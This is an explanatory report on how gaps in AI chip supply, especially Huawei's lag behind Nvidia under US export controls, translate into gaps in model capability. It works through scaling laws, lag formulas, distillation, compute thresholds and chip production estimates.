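# How gaps in AI hardware translate into gaps in model capability

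## The question, the layers of the AI stack and the units of measurement

Developers of large AI models work with very unequal hardware. Some buy the newest chips by the hundred thousand, while others have older chips, fewer of them and less money. How much this disadvantage reduces the capability of their models is disputed. The best-documented case is the rivalry between the United States and China, because the US government has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to Chinese buyers since 2022.

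In that case, the estimated gap is much larger for chips than for models. Somala and Bye (2026) estimated in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, is about four years behind the American firm Nvidia. Estimates for models are mostly in months. Epoch AI, the research group for which Somala and Bye write, found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), placed a leading Chinese model about eight months behind.

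Part of the contrast arises because Huawei's position reflects only the chips that China designs for itself, while Chinese developers have also trained on foreign ones. According to RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), errors in the 2022 rules let Nvidia sell China slightly modified chips, which enabled the rise of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Hampton (2025), in *Can China Build Advanced AI Without Advanced Chips?*, also points to stockpiling, smuggling and the rental of American chips through cloud services. A Chinese developer's hardware lag is therefore probably shorter than four years, though Huawei's catalogue can't be used to determine by how much. A several-fold difference in total computing power still remains, and understanding its effect requires tracing it from the chip to the finished model.

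### From chip to finished model

The AI stack runs from chips through clusters, compute budgets and training methods to models and their use. Each layer has its own unit of measurement, and there is no fixed rate for converting one unit into another.

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and a chip's speed is the number of FLOP it can perform per second. Manufacturers quote a peak speed, which depends on how many bits represent each number. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's B300 peaks at 13.5 × 10^15 FLOP per second on four-bit numbers and is slower on longer ones. Memory also affects a chip's actual speed, because the arithmetic units sit idle when data reaches them late.

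To add up chips of different kinds, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (a model that first shipped in 2022) that would supply the same computing power. They divide a chip's processing power by that of an H100 and multiply by the number of chips. RAND estimates that the roughly 3 million pieces of computing silicon that Huawei obtained from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, through a proxy company, equal about 1 million H100s. The measure compares processing power on paper and leaves out memory, networking and software. Epoch AI warns that it probably overstates what Huawei's chips deliver in practice, because Nvidia's software is far more mature.

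The frontier, meaning the most capable models at a given date, now requires tens of thousands of chips working together in a cluster. Chips in a cluster wait for data and for one another, so a real training run achieves only a share of their peak speed. That share is the utilisation. Together these quantities give the training compute, the total FLOP spent on training one model:

training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP per second × utilisation × seconds of training

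A cluster of 10,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, performs about 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days at 40 per cent utilisation. A rival with the same number of chips at half the speed and 30 per cent utilisation performs about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP in the same time, so a twofold gap in chip speed becomes a 2.7-fold gap in training compute. Losses between the layers of the stack, in this case from lower utilisation, can therefore widen a hardware gap. The rival can cancel the compute gap by training for eight months instead of three, and a larger cluster can also narrow it.

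The layer above the single cluster is the compute budget, which is all the computing power a developer can pay for over some period. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the American developer's compute spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Research experiments, final training runs and service to customers all draw on this budget, and RAND points out that even American companies use only a fraction of their compute to train frontier models. A poorer developer can concentrate its compute on one training run and come close to a richer developer on that run, but this leaves it less compute for experiments and customers.

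Training compute is the best-known measure of a training run. Our World in Data, drawing on Epoch AI's database, estimates that the training compute of notable models has grown roughly 4.3-fold a year since 2010. The highest estimate is about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. About half of the notable models have no public figure, and many of those are among the newest leading models.

In pretraining, one stage of a training run, the model learns to predict the next piece of a text. If it gives the correct piece a probability p, its loss on that piece is −log p. The pretraining loss is the average of these losses over text the model has not seen, and lower is better. Developers often report it as perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 4 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely continuations. A scaling law is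 a fitted formula that predicts the loss from the training compute, the size of the model and the amount of data.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed the measure as a common yardstick between developers, which works only if they all test on the same text. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) explains that OpenAI's published losses come from a fixed dataset taken from OpenAI's own code. These losses can therefore be used to compare OpenAI's models with each other but not with other developers' models.

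After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning to reward the model for good answers or completed tasks. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining but does not depend on this later stage. Two developers may therefore reach the same loss but have finished models that differ considerably in capability.

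Training efficiency measures methods by how little training compute they need to reach a given capability. Its improvement over time is often called algorithmic progress. Hampton cites an estimate by researchers at MIT and Epoch AI that the compute needed for a language model to reach a set level of performance halved every eight to nine months between 2012 and 2023. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in training efficiency since a base year. A run of 10^25 FLOP with methods four times as efficient as those of the base year counts as 4 × 10^25 FLOP of effective compute.

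For the finished model, the usual instrument is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a score. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one capability score per model, on a scale where Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet of June 2024 stands at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025 at 150. The index makes the effect of better methods visible. In the data of Epoch AI, the original GPT-4 of March 2023 took an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP and scores about 126, while the version of DeepSeek-V3 from March 2025 took 3.4 × 10^24, a sixth as much, and scores about 137. (This is not a clean measure of training efficiency, since DeepSeek may have gained something from the outputs of other developers' models.)

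CAISI built a similar scale on a model from educational testing, in which the chance that an AI model solves a task depends only on the difference between the model's capability θ and the task's difficulty δ:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

On the published scale, a 200-point gain triples the odds of success. That would raise a model's success rate on a task from 50 to 75 per cent, but from 90 to only about 96 per cent. Two models can therefore have similar percentages on an easy benchmark despite a wide gap in capability.

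Lag is the time a follower takes to match a capability the leader has already shown. CAISI estimated a lag of eight months because DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, the model looked level with American models only two months old, so any estimate of lag depends on the tests used.

The last layer is use. Inference compute, the computing power used to run a trained model, limits how many copies can work at once and how long each can reason. Once a model is in use, a rival developer can also collect its answers and train a weaker model on them. This is called distillation, and it can give the rival capability that its own hardware did not produce.

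### Three meanings of "linear"

The claim that model capability follows hardware linearly can mean that a developer with a tenth of the compute gets a tenth of the capability. This proportional reading requires a scale with a true zero, which neither the ECI nor CAISI's scale has. A model that scored 75 on the ECI, half of GPT-5's score, would not be half as capable as GPT-5. The proportional reading makes more sense for quantities that can be counted, such as the number of tasks a company's models complete in a day.

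On a fixed-points reading, every tenfold gap in compute produces the same gap in capability points, wherever on the scale it falls: capability = a + b × log10(compute). A hundredfold gap in compute then produces a gap of 2b points, and a 25-fold gap produces about 1.4b. Capability is linear in the logarithm of compute, so a developer with less compute falls behind by far less than if capability were proportional to compute. Whether b is the same for every developer and from year to year is an open question.

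There is little arithmetical reason to expect a developer whose chip designs are four years old to have models that are four years behind, as the equal-lag reading implies. If training compute grows 4.3-fold a year, a developer four years behind that trend has about 340 times less compute than one keeping up with it. Somala and Bye put the whole gap between Huawei's and Nvidia's output in 2026 at about 25-fold, which corresponds to about 2.2 years of such growth, before any allowance for foreign chips, longer training runs or better methods.

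A gap measured in points can also change differently from the same gap measured in months. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone may download, have trailed the best closed ones by 8 ECI points, or four months, which implies a pace of two points a month. Between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 the pace was closer to one and a half points a month, at which the same 8 points would have meant more than five months. A follower's lag in months can therefore shrink while its lag in points stays the same, if the leader speeds up. A finding that contradicts one of these three readings may be consistent with another, so each kind of evidence has to be checked against all three.

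### The main positions

Some people believe that compute decides who leads in AI. Huawei's rotating chairman Xu Zhijun, quoted in China Economic Review's *Huawei unveils three-year AI chip roadmap*, called computing power "the core of AI" and the most critical element for China. Xu has a commercial interest in this view because Huawei sells chips, but the American export controls rest on the same belief.

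Others argue that better methods make up for missing chips. Brendan Burke, an analyst at the research firm Futurum, says scarcity pushed Chinese developers to cut the computing resources needed for attention by an order of magnitude (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening*). Attention is the step in which a model relates each piece of a text to the others. Hampton reports the standing objection that developers may need a great deal of compute to find and test such improvements.

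A more suspicious view is that the capability gap is larger than it looks because followers train on the outputs of leaders' models. Osmonbekov recounts that in September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of buying subscriptions to American models in bulk and training on the outputs, and that China's foreign ministry called the charge "groundless". If the agencies are right, benchmark scores overstate what the followers could do without access to the leaders' models.

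In its commentary, RAND places the gap more in how much AI a country can run than in how good its best model is. It compares AI systems to employees and argues that the United States, with roughly ten times China's compute, can put proportionally more of them to work, even if the best Chinese model is just as good. This applies the proportional reading to the quantity of AI instead of its quality.

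These positions are largely compatible. A developer short of chips may invent methods that need less compute, distil a rival's model and still be unable to serve many customers. The dispute is over how much each of these matters.

### Why the answer matters

Forecasts of the AI balance between countries depend on how hardware gaps translate into capability gaps. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that American policymakers had taken comfort in estimates of a lead of six to 12 months until that summer, when a new model from the Chinese developer Moonshot cast doubt on it. By November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) was again describing a Chinese lag, of up to nine months, and pointed to export controls and a crackdown on distillation. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to remain about four years behind in hardware until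 2030. Depending on how hardware affects capability, that could imply a growing lag in models, a stable one or none at all.

Rules on chips face the same uncertainty. Hampton distinguishes between relative and absolute aims. Chip controls may keep a rival behind the leader without preventing it from reaching a particular dangerous capability, because better methods make that capability achievable with ever smaller clusters.

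Laws that apply above a certain amount of training compute have a similar weakness. In *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, the Chinese news portal 凤凰网 (2026) reported Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish's disclosure that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Anthropic called that figure a starting point for regulation when it supported the California bill SB 53, but since June it has proposed 10^25. Even a lower threshold would soon be too high. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight to nine months, a threshold meant to catch that capability has to fall tenfold in roughly two and a half years.

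*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) observed after the disclosure that international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters would have the same problem, because clusters too small to attract monitoring might be enough for dangerous models. A reply to that post cautioned that the claim covers only "most" of the year's Claude models, so the strongest ones could have used more than 10^26.

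## Theory: what scaling laws say a compute gap is worth

How much capability a developer loses by having less training compute is a question that scaling laws answer most exactly for pretraining loss. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, use the following law, where L is a language model's loss and C is its training compute in FLOP:

L = 1070 × C^−0.155 + 1.7

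The 1.7 is the irreducible loss. Text is partly unpredictable, so even a perfect model would sometimes guess the next word wrongly. Extra compute lowers only the rest, the reducible loss. At any scale, ten times the compute cuts the reducible loss by about 30 per cent (10^−0.155 ≈ 0.70). Halving the reducible loss takes roughly 90 times the compute (2^(1/0.155)).

| Training compute (FLOP) | Reducible loss | Total loss | Perplexity |
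|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 0.204 | 1.904 | 6.7 |
| 10^25 | 0.143 | 1.843 | 6.3 |
| 10^26 | 0.100 | 1.800 | 6.0 |

A developer limited to 10^24 FLOP when the leader uses 10^25 has a total loss only about 3 per cent higher. The next tenfold increase in compute lowers loss by 0.043, compared with 0.061 for the increase from 10^24 to 10^25.

Such differences are small but easy to detect. Gundlach and colleagues calculate how much text an ideal observer would need to tell which of two models predicts better, given the probabilities both models assign to each token (a word or piece of a word). At 95 per cent confidence, the average number of tokens needed is about 2.65 divided by the difference in loss. For a difference of 0.061, that is about 43 tokens, or a couple of sentences.

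### How firm the exponent is

The exponent of 0.155 goes back to a 2022 study by Hoffmann and colleagues, known as Chinchilla. They fitted the loss to a model's number of parameters N (its adjustable internal values) and the number of tokens D in its training text:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

Training takes about 6ND FLOP, so a developer with a fixed budget has to trade model size (N) against training text (D). *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) sets out the best split, in which N grows with compute C as C^(β/(α+β)) and D as C^(α/(α+β)). Both terms of the loss formula then shrink as C^−γ, with γ = αβ/(α+β). Chinchilla's values of 0.339 for α and 0.285 for β give a γ of 0.155. A later re-analysis of the same data corrected the fit and gives 0.178. With that value, ten times the compute cuts the reducible loss by 34 per cent, and halving it takes about 49 times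 the compute.

An older formula, from Jared Kaplan and colleagues in 2020, has no irreducible term and an exponent of only 0.057. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys the literature and finds exponents near 0.05 in almost every study that leaves the term out. These exponents apply to the total loss, so they are not comparable with exponents from formulas that include the term, which apply only to the reducible part. Pearce and Song trace most of the difference to the 2020 study's small models, its way of counting parameters and the missing term, which they recommend including. For models the size of today's largest, a pure power law with an exponent of 0.05 puts the effect of a tenfold compute gap at 11 per cent of total loss, compared with 3 per cent in the table.

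Even the formula with the irreducible term has errors of about that size. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) fitted it to two sets of training runs and used it to predict larger runs outside each set. Its predictions were off by an average of 2.5 per cent for one set and 5.2 per cent for the other, so nobody could reliably rank two developers' models by putting their budgets into the formula. The difference between two predictions may still be about right if both err in the same direction. Videau and colleagues propose raising the sum of the two terms to a further power. With the best split between model size and training text, this still gives a power law in compute, so the reasoning below doesn't depend on which formula is right.

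### From loss to finished tasks

Loss matters to users only because it affects which tasks a model can finish. Gundlach and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve relating models' estimated loss to their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. The curve is flat at both ends and steep in the middle, so a small difference in loss between two models produces a clear difference in scores only if the exam is moderately hard for both.

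In a follow-up, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, derive a curve of this kind. A model with reducible loss l gives the right token a probability of about e^−l. If an answer depends on T tokens that must all be right, and mistakes are independent, the model answers correctly with probability e^(−lT). Applied to the losses above, this gives the following success rates:

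| Tokens that must all be right | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 87% | 90% |
| 10 | 13% | 24% | 37% |
| 30 | 0.2% | 1.4% | 5% |

The model with a tenth of the compute scores five points lower on one-token questions. It gets 30-token answers right about a sixth as often as the other model, although the difference in loss is the same.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) applies the same arithmetic to tasks with many steps. If a model gets each step right with probability p and can't repair a mistake, it completes t steps with probability p^t. It therefore completes a 100-step task about 37 per cent of the time at 99 per cent accuracy per step, and about 13 per cent of the time at 98 per cent. The longest task it can complete with success rate s has ln s / ln p steps. For a success rate of one half, that is about 69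 steps at 99 per cent accuracy and 34 at 98 per cent, so halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of task the model can complete.

To test this, Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The task needs no outside knowledge and no planning. All but the smallest models made almost no mistakes on the first turn, yet the accuracy of the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50 per cent within 15 turns. Larger models lasted much longer than smaller ones, as the theory predicts. But p fell during the task instead of staying constant, partly because models make more mistakes when their earlier ones are in the context. This decline would put a weak model further behind a strong one than p^t implies, while the ability to correct mistakes would help the weak model.

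*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates more directly how compute affects the length of task a model can complete. It uses the time horizon defined by the evaluation organisation METR, which is how long a skilled person would need for the software tasks that a model completes with 50% success. The paper compares models within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose members differ in training compute but hardly at all in method. The horizon grew roughly as C^0.454, where C is training compute, so ten times the compute multiplied it by 2.8. If errors per step fell only in proportion to the reducible loss, the horizon would grow as C^0.155, and ten times the compute would multiply it by 1.4.

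So task length seems to depend on compute more strongly than the loss formula alone suggests. But the evidence is thin. It comes from two model families, Whitfill and colleagues inferred many of the horizons from benchmark scores, and the curve flattened somewhat for the largest models.

### From a compute gap to a lag

The lag in time is easier to calculate, because it doesn't depend on how loss turns into capability. Suppose that capability, on whatever scale, rises with effective compute, and that effective compute grows by a factor of g each year for leader and follower alike. A follower with k times less compute and the same methods reaches the leader's present level once growth has made up the factor k, which means g^lag = k. Therefore:

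lag = ln k / ln g

If training compute grows fourfold and training efficiency threefold a year, g is 12. A tenfold gap then corresponds to ln 10 / ln 12 = 0.93 years, or about 11 months. The lag grows slowly with the size of the gap, as the table shows in months:

| Compute gap (k) | g = 4 (compute grows, methods stand still) | g = 12 | g = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 10 | 5 | 4 |
| 10-fold | 20 | 11 | 8 |
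| 25-fold | 28 | 16 | 11 |
| 100-fold | 40 | 22 | 16 |

Fourfold growth in compute is a cautious assumption. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 per cent interval of fourfold to sixfold. Fivefold growth would shorten the 11 months to about 10. Growth in training efficiency is harder to measure, and statistical studies disagree about its rate.

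Shared progress in methods shortens the time lag that a compute gap implies. If compute grows fourfold a year and methods don't improve, the 25-fold gap between Huawei's and Nvidia's output corresponds to a lag of about 2.3 years. If methods also become three times as efficient each year for both sides, the lag falls to about 1.3 years.

If capability points rise with the logarithm of effective compute, a k-fold gap corresponds to the same number of points whatever g is, so faster progress shortens only the lag in time. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the best score on the ECI has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. For models without this ability, the pace is 6 points a year. A follower 7 points behind would lag by 14 months at the slower pace and 6 months at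 the faster one.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) had already described this mechanism in general terms. As compute efficiency improves, a given level of performance costs less to reach, which the paper calls the access effect. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on the ImageNet benchmark, for example, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Every developer, including the leader, can also do more with a given budget, which the paper calls the performance effect. By the time a follower reaches a level, the leader has therefore moved past it. Pilz and colleagues see an exception where performance has a ceiling, as in reading handwritten digits, because the leader has little room to improve.

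When the two developers grow at different rates, the formula uses the follower's g, because the lag is the time the follower needs to reach the leader's current level. Suppose the leader's compute grows fourfold a year and the follower's threefold, and both also gain threefold a year in efficiency. A tenfold compute gap then means a lag of about 13 months. A year later the gap is 13-fold and the lag is about 14 months.

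### A fixed budget against a growing one

Gundlach and colleagues consider the extreme case of a small developer whose budget never grows. It spends $1,000 on training, which buys about 10^20 FLOP at the start. Every year hardware delivers 1.4 times as many FLOP per dollar and methods become 2.8 times as efficient, for everyone. The leader starts from the same budget but also multiplies its spending by 3.57 each year. The small developer's effective compute therefore grows 3.9-fold a year and the leader's 14-fold. After t years the gap in loss is:

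ΔL = A[(g_h × g_a)^t × C0]^−α − A[(g_h × g_a × g_i)^t × C0]^−α

Here g_h, g_a and g_i are the yearly growth factors of hardware, methods and the leader's spending, C0 is the starting compute, and A and α are the 1070 and 0.155 of the scaling law. The gap starts at zero and widens as the leader pulls ahead. Later it closes, because the leader has little reducible loss left to remove while the small developer still has plenty. Setting the derivative to zero gives the time at which the gap is widest:

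t* = 1/(α × ln g_i) × ln[ ln(g_h × g_a × g_i) / ln(g_h × g_a) ]

Gundlach and colleagues call this the inflection time, although it marks the peak of the gap. With their values, it comes after 3.3 years, when the two losses differ by about 0.20. After ten years the difference falls to 0.09, even though the leader by then spends about 340,000 times as much. After 20 years it is about 0.01. They therefore expect "meek" models, those with small budgets, to end up close to the best. The timing depends on the exponent, and they put the peak at about ten years when they use the 0.057 from the 2020 formula.

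Their own check against real models gave mixed results. On a harder version of MMLU, the gap between the best models within a fixed price range and the best models overall narrowed. For models of a fixed size, which is closer to a fixed training budget, the gap looked constant or even growing, and they called the data inconclusive.

The same small developer falls steadily further behind the leader in time. Its effective compute grows about half as fast as the leader's on a logarithmic scale, so after ten years it has roughly as much as the leader had after five. Its lag has grown from zero to almost five years, even though its disadvantage in loss has been shrinking since the fourth year.

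Fogelson and colleagues, who include all three researchers behind the "meek models" argument, have since limited it to certain kinds of performance measure. They keep the same two developers and ask on which measures the gap between them disappears in the long run. It always disappears on a measure with an upper limit, such as a benchmark with a maximum score of 100 per cent, because both developers approach that limit.

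For a measure P(C) without an upper limit, Fogelson and colleagues prove that the gap disappears only if P(C) grows more slowly than log log C, meaning that P(C) / log log C tends to zero. The proof assumes that the slope of P against log log C eventually only rises or only falls. The dividing line is log log C because the gap on that scale approaches a positive constant. If the two effective computes are a^t × C0 and b^t × C0, with b larger than a, their logarithms are t × ln a + ln C0 and t × ln b + ln C0, and the ratio of the larger to the smaller tends to ln b / ln a. Taking the logarithm again turns this ratio into a difference, which therefore also tends to a constant.

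Almost no unbounded measure in practical use grows that slowly. Log log C rises by only 2 per cent between 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP. A capability score that rises with log C grows far faster, and on that scale the developer with the fixed budget falls further behind by the same number of points every year, without limit.

Fogelson and colleagues illustrate the difference with two software engineers who use coding agents. One checks the agent's work every few hours and wants it to be correct each time. Success can't exceed 100 per cent, so this engineer will eventually notice little difference between an expensive model and a cheap one. The other wants to hand over the longest task that the agent can complete at a tolerable risk of failure. Task length has no limit, and for this engineer the expensive model's lead keeps growing.

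They quantify this using METR's trend for 2019 to 2025, in which the time horizon doubled every seven months, and assume both developers start level with GPT-4 in March 2023. On these stylised assumptions, the leader's model completes 87 per cent of four-hour tasks after five years and the fixed-budget model completes 41 per cent. After ten years, the figures are over 99 and 92 per cent. But between years five and ten, the leader's time horizon grows from about 15 times the other's to more than 200 times.

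Many measures come in such pairs, one with a ceiling and one without. Accuracy stops at 100 per cent, but the number of nines in 99.9 or 99.99 per cent can keep rising. A chess program on a cheap phone beats any human, so its win rate against people can't improve much, but its playing strength can. If the leader's program plays the follower's, the result depends on the ratio of their strengths, even if both can beat any human.

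Most real followers are in a milder position than the developer with $1,000, because their budgets grow too. If a follower always has a tenth of the leader's compute, fewer of its gaps widen:

| Measure | Follower always has a tenth of the leader's compute | Follower's budget never grows |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | Gap shrinks | Gap widens, then shrinks |
| Success on a fixed set of tasks | Gap widens, then shrinks | Gap widens, then shrinks |
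| Points that rise with log C | Gap stays the same | Gap widens |
| Ratio of time horizons | Stays the same | Widens |
| Lag in time | Stays the same | Widens |

Fogelson and colleagues conclude that chip controls only delay a rival's access to capabilities that become dangerous once a model crosses some threshold. Where the side with the stronger model wins, as may be true of attack and defence in computer security, controls could preserve an advantage for as long as the compute gap lasts.

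### Text, shared methods and reinforcement learning

All of these results assume that developers have enough text, share their methods and gain capability mainly from predicting text.

With Chinchilla's original constants, training optimally with 10^26 FLOP takes about 39 trillion tokens of text, and each further tenfold increase in compute multiplies that amount by about 3.5. If good text runs short, the leader reaches the limit first and gets less from its extra compute than the law predicts, so the compute gap is worth less. The Chinchilla formula probably understates this effect, because Videau and colleagues found that a larger model and more text together lower the loss by more than the sum of their separate effects. A leader that could enlarge only its model would miss that additional gain.

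The assumption that both sides share methods matters more for the lag. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) starts from the point that a method that helps both sides equally leaves a tenfold compute gap at tenfold. But methods rarely reach everyone at once. Even a follower that learned of a new method on the day of its release would need a new training run, which might take three months. If methods arrive d years late, the lag grows by d × ln g_a / ln g, where g_a is the yearly growth in training efficiency. With g_a at 3 and g at 12, a six-month delay lengthens an 11-month lag to about 14 months.

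A follower that had to discover every method for itself would do worse. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, developers improve their methods by running experiments, which take compute, so a shortage of chips also leads to worse methods. They cite an estimate for OpenAI that implies training efficiency rises in the long run as research input to the power of 0.95. If compute were the only research input, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would have about a ninth of its training efficiency. The follower would then have almost 90 times less effective compute and lag by about 22 months. But the same estimate gives researchers about two-thirds of the weight in research input, so a follower with as many researchers as the leader would be about 15 months behind.

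Some methods also help large training runs more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives the example of switching from the 2020 advice on how to split compute between model size and text to Chinchilla's advice, which saves a different share of compute at each scale. Citing that paper, Fogelson and colleagues note that much of the measured progress in methods gives a larger compute multiplier at larger scales. Suppose a method is worth three times the compute at 10^24 FLOP and four times at 10^25. If one developer trains at each scale and both adopt the method, the tenfold gap between them becomes a 13-fold gap in effective compute.

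Distillation helps the follower. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that it could shrink a tenfold compute gap severalfold, though probably not close it. If distillation cut the gap by a factor of three, the 11-month lag would fall to about six months.

But a follower that depends on the leader in this way may be weaker than its lag suggests. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a follower that advances partly through its own research and partly by absorbing the leader's knowledge at a rate proportional to the gap between them. In his illustrative calibration, when the follower is six months behind, 81 per cent of its progress initially comes from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, because it absorbs less as the gap narrows. With as much compute as the leader, it would need 4.4 months.

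Reinforcement learning is the hardest part of modern training to fit into the theory. The "meek models" result depends on every developer approaching the same limit, the irreducible loss of human text. Gundlach and colleagues are uncertain whether it holds for models that learn from trial and error or from data they generate themselves, since such models can acquire skills that human text doesn't contain. There may then be no common limit for the follower to approach.

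Reinforcement learning also weakens the link between pretraining loss and what a model can do. In the running-total test of Sinha and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 could not complete four steps in a single turn when it had to answer directly, while DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning version of the same model, completed more than 100. Under the formulas above, no plausible difference in pretraining compute would have that effect.

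Such a jump can help or hurt a follower. Several developers released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one, o1, and Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, compared with a speculative 4 × 10^25 for o1. A new method that spreads this quickly can be worth more to a follower than a tenfold increase in compute. But Epoch AI also argues that distillation alone is unlikely to give a model reasoning ability across many kinds of task, and that followers will probably have to run large-scale reinforcement learning themselves. In that case the compute gap matters again at a later stage of training, which a scaling law fitted to pretraining loss doesn't cover.

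## Measurements of chips and clusters: how much of a chip gap reaches a training run

Scaling laws start from a gap in training compute, but outsiders can usually count only chips. Getting from one to the other takes the four factors of training compute and a fifth, the share of its chips that a developer gives to the run:

training compute = chips owned × peak speed × utilisation × running time × share of the chips given to the run

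Because the factors multiply, several modest disadvantages can combine into a large one. Suppose a follower has half as many chips as the leader, each half as fast, and reaches 30 per cent utilisation where the leader reaches 40. Its usable computing power is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75, or less than a fifth, of the leader's. But if the follower trains for six months while the leader trains for three, and gives the run 60 per cent of its chips while the leader gives 20, it gains a factor of 2 × 3 and ends up with slightly more training compute than the leader.

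Concentrating chips on one run leaves fewer for other work, and a longer run delays the model. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, as in the theoretical examples, doubling the training compute shortens a follower's lag by 3.3 months, but three extra months of training cancel nearly all of that gain. Longer runs therefore help a follower reach a given capability but do little to shorten its lag.

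### Huawei and Nvidia in 2026

Somala and Bye compare the number of chips and their peak speed. Huawei's flagship for 2026, the Ascend 950, peaks at 2 × 10^15 FLOP per second on four-bit numbers, about a seventh of the B300's speed. On eight-bit numbers, it is about half as fast as the 2022 H100, and the four-year lag in chips is based on this comparison.

Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia to make 5.9 million. Huawei's chips would equal 880,000 H100s in computing power and Nvidia's 23 million. The gap is about 25-fold because Huawei would make about a quarter as many chips, each about a seventh as fast. Even at the ends of Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges that most favour Huawei, its output would be only 6 per cent of Nvidia's.

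The estimate for Huawei comes from a model of its memory supply. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory placed beside the processor, and Chinese factories make little of it. Epoch AI estimates that domestic HBM is enough for only 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips. Another 510,000 use stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM, and the remaining 750,000, a variant called the 950PR, use slower memory. If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, the gap in output would be almost 200-fold, because Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM and pairs each gigabyte with 2.7 times as much computing power.

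Even the 25-fold figure may understate Huawei's disadvantage in training. Half of the company's 2026 output consists of 950PR chips, which it designed for prefill, the stage in which a finished model reads a user's request before writing an answer.

### Why the lag in chips may last until 2030

Huawei sped up its plans in September 2026. AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) reports that the Ascend 960DT will launch in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third. ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026) reports that the 960DT, which Huawei intends for training and generating answers, will have 2.4 times the memory bandwidth of the Ascend 950. Shilov's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap* (2026) reports that the 960PR's four-bit speed is twice what Huawei had led people to expect. Somala and Bye, writing a week later,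 put the target at a sevenfold improvement over two generations.

Somala and Bye still expect the four-year lag to last, because Nvidia can make the same improvements from a better starting point. Denser transistors can make a chip faster. SMIC, the Chinese manufacturer on which Huawei depends, fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, while the process that Taiwan's TSMC uses for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits about 224 million. Export controls keep SMIC from buying the machines it would need to catch up, and its next process increases density by only about 20 per cent.

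Huawei can also use larger pieces of silicon, or more of them per chip, but larger pieces are more likely to contain a defect. In an example from Epoch AI, a process that produces 70 per cent good pieces at 137 square millimetres produces only 12 per cent at 800. Raising peak speed this way can therefore reduce the number of chips Huawei makes, and it is already behind on both. This probably explains why the Ascend 950 has much less silicon than its predecessor, the 910C. Epoch AI rates the 910C at 0.76 of an H100 and the 950 at about half, although it compares the 910C on 16-bit numbers because that chip has no native eight-bit mode.

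Huawei's long-term plan is to stack layers of transistors. The first Ascend chip built this way should arrive in 2030. Nvidia will reportedly do the same in 2028, with much denser layers.

Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in peak speed to grow from about 7-fold to 17.5-fold in 2027. Huawei's lag could still stay at three to four years, because Nvidia's newest generations bring larger jumps than its older ones did. Huawei's memory shortage should ease, with Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM shrinking to 11-fold by 2028. But Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte should grow to 9-fold by then, so with domestic memory alone Huawei would still produce about 100 times less computing power. Even on optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Huawei's output in 2030 would be 12 to 18 per cent of what Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2028.

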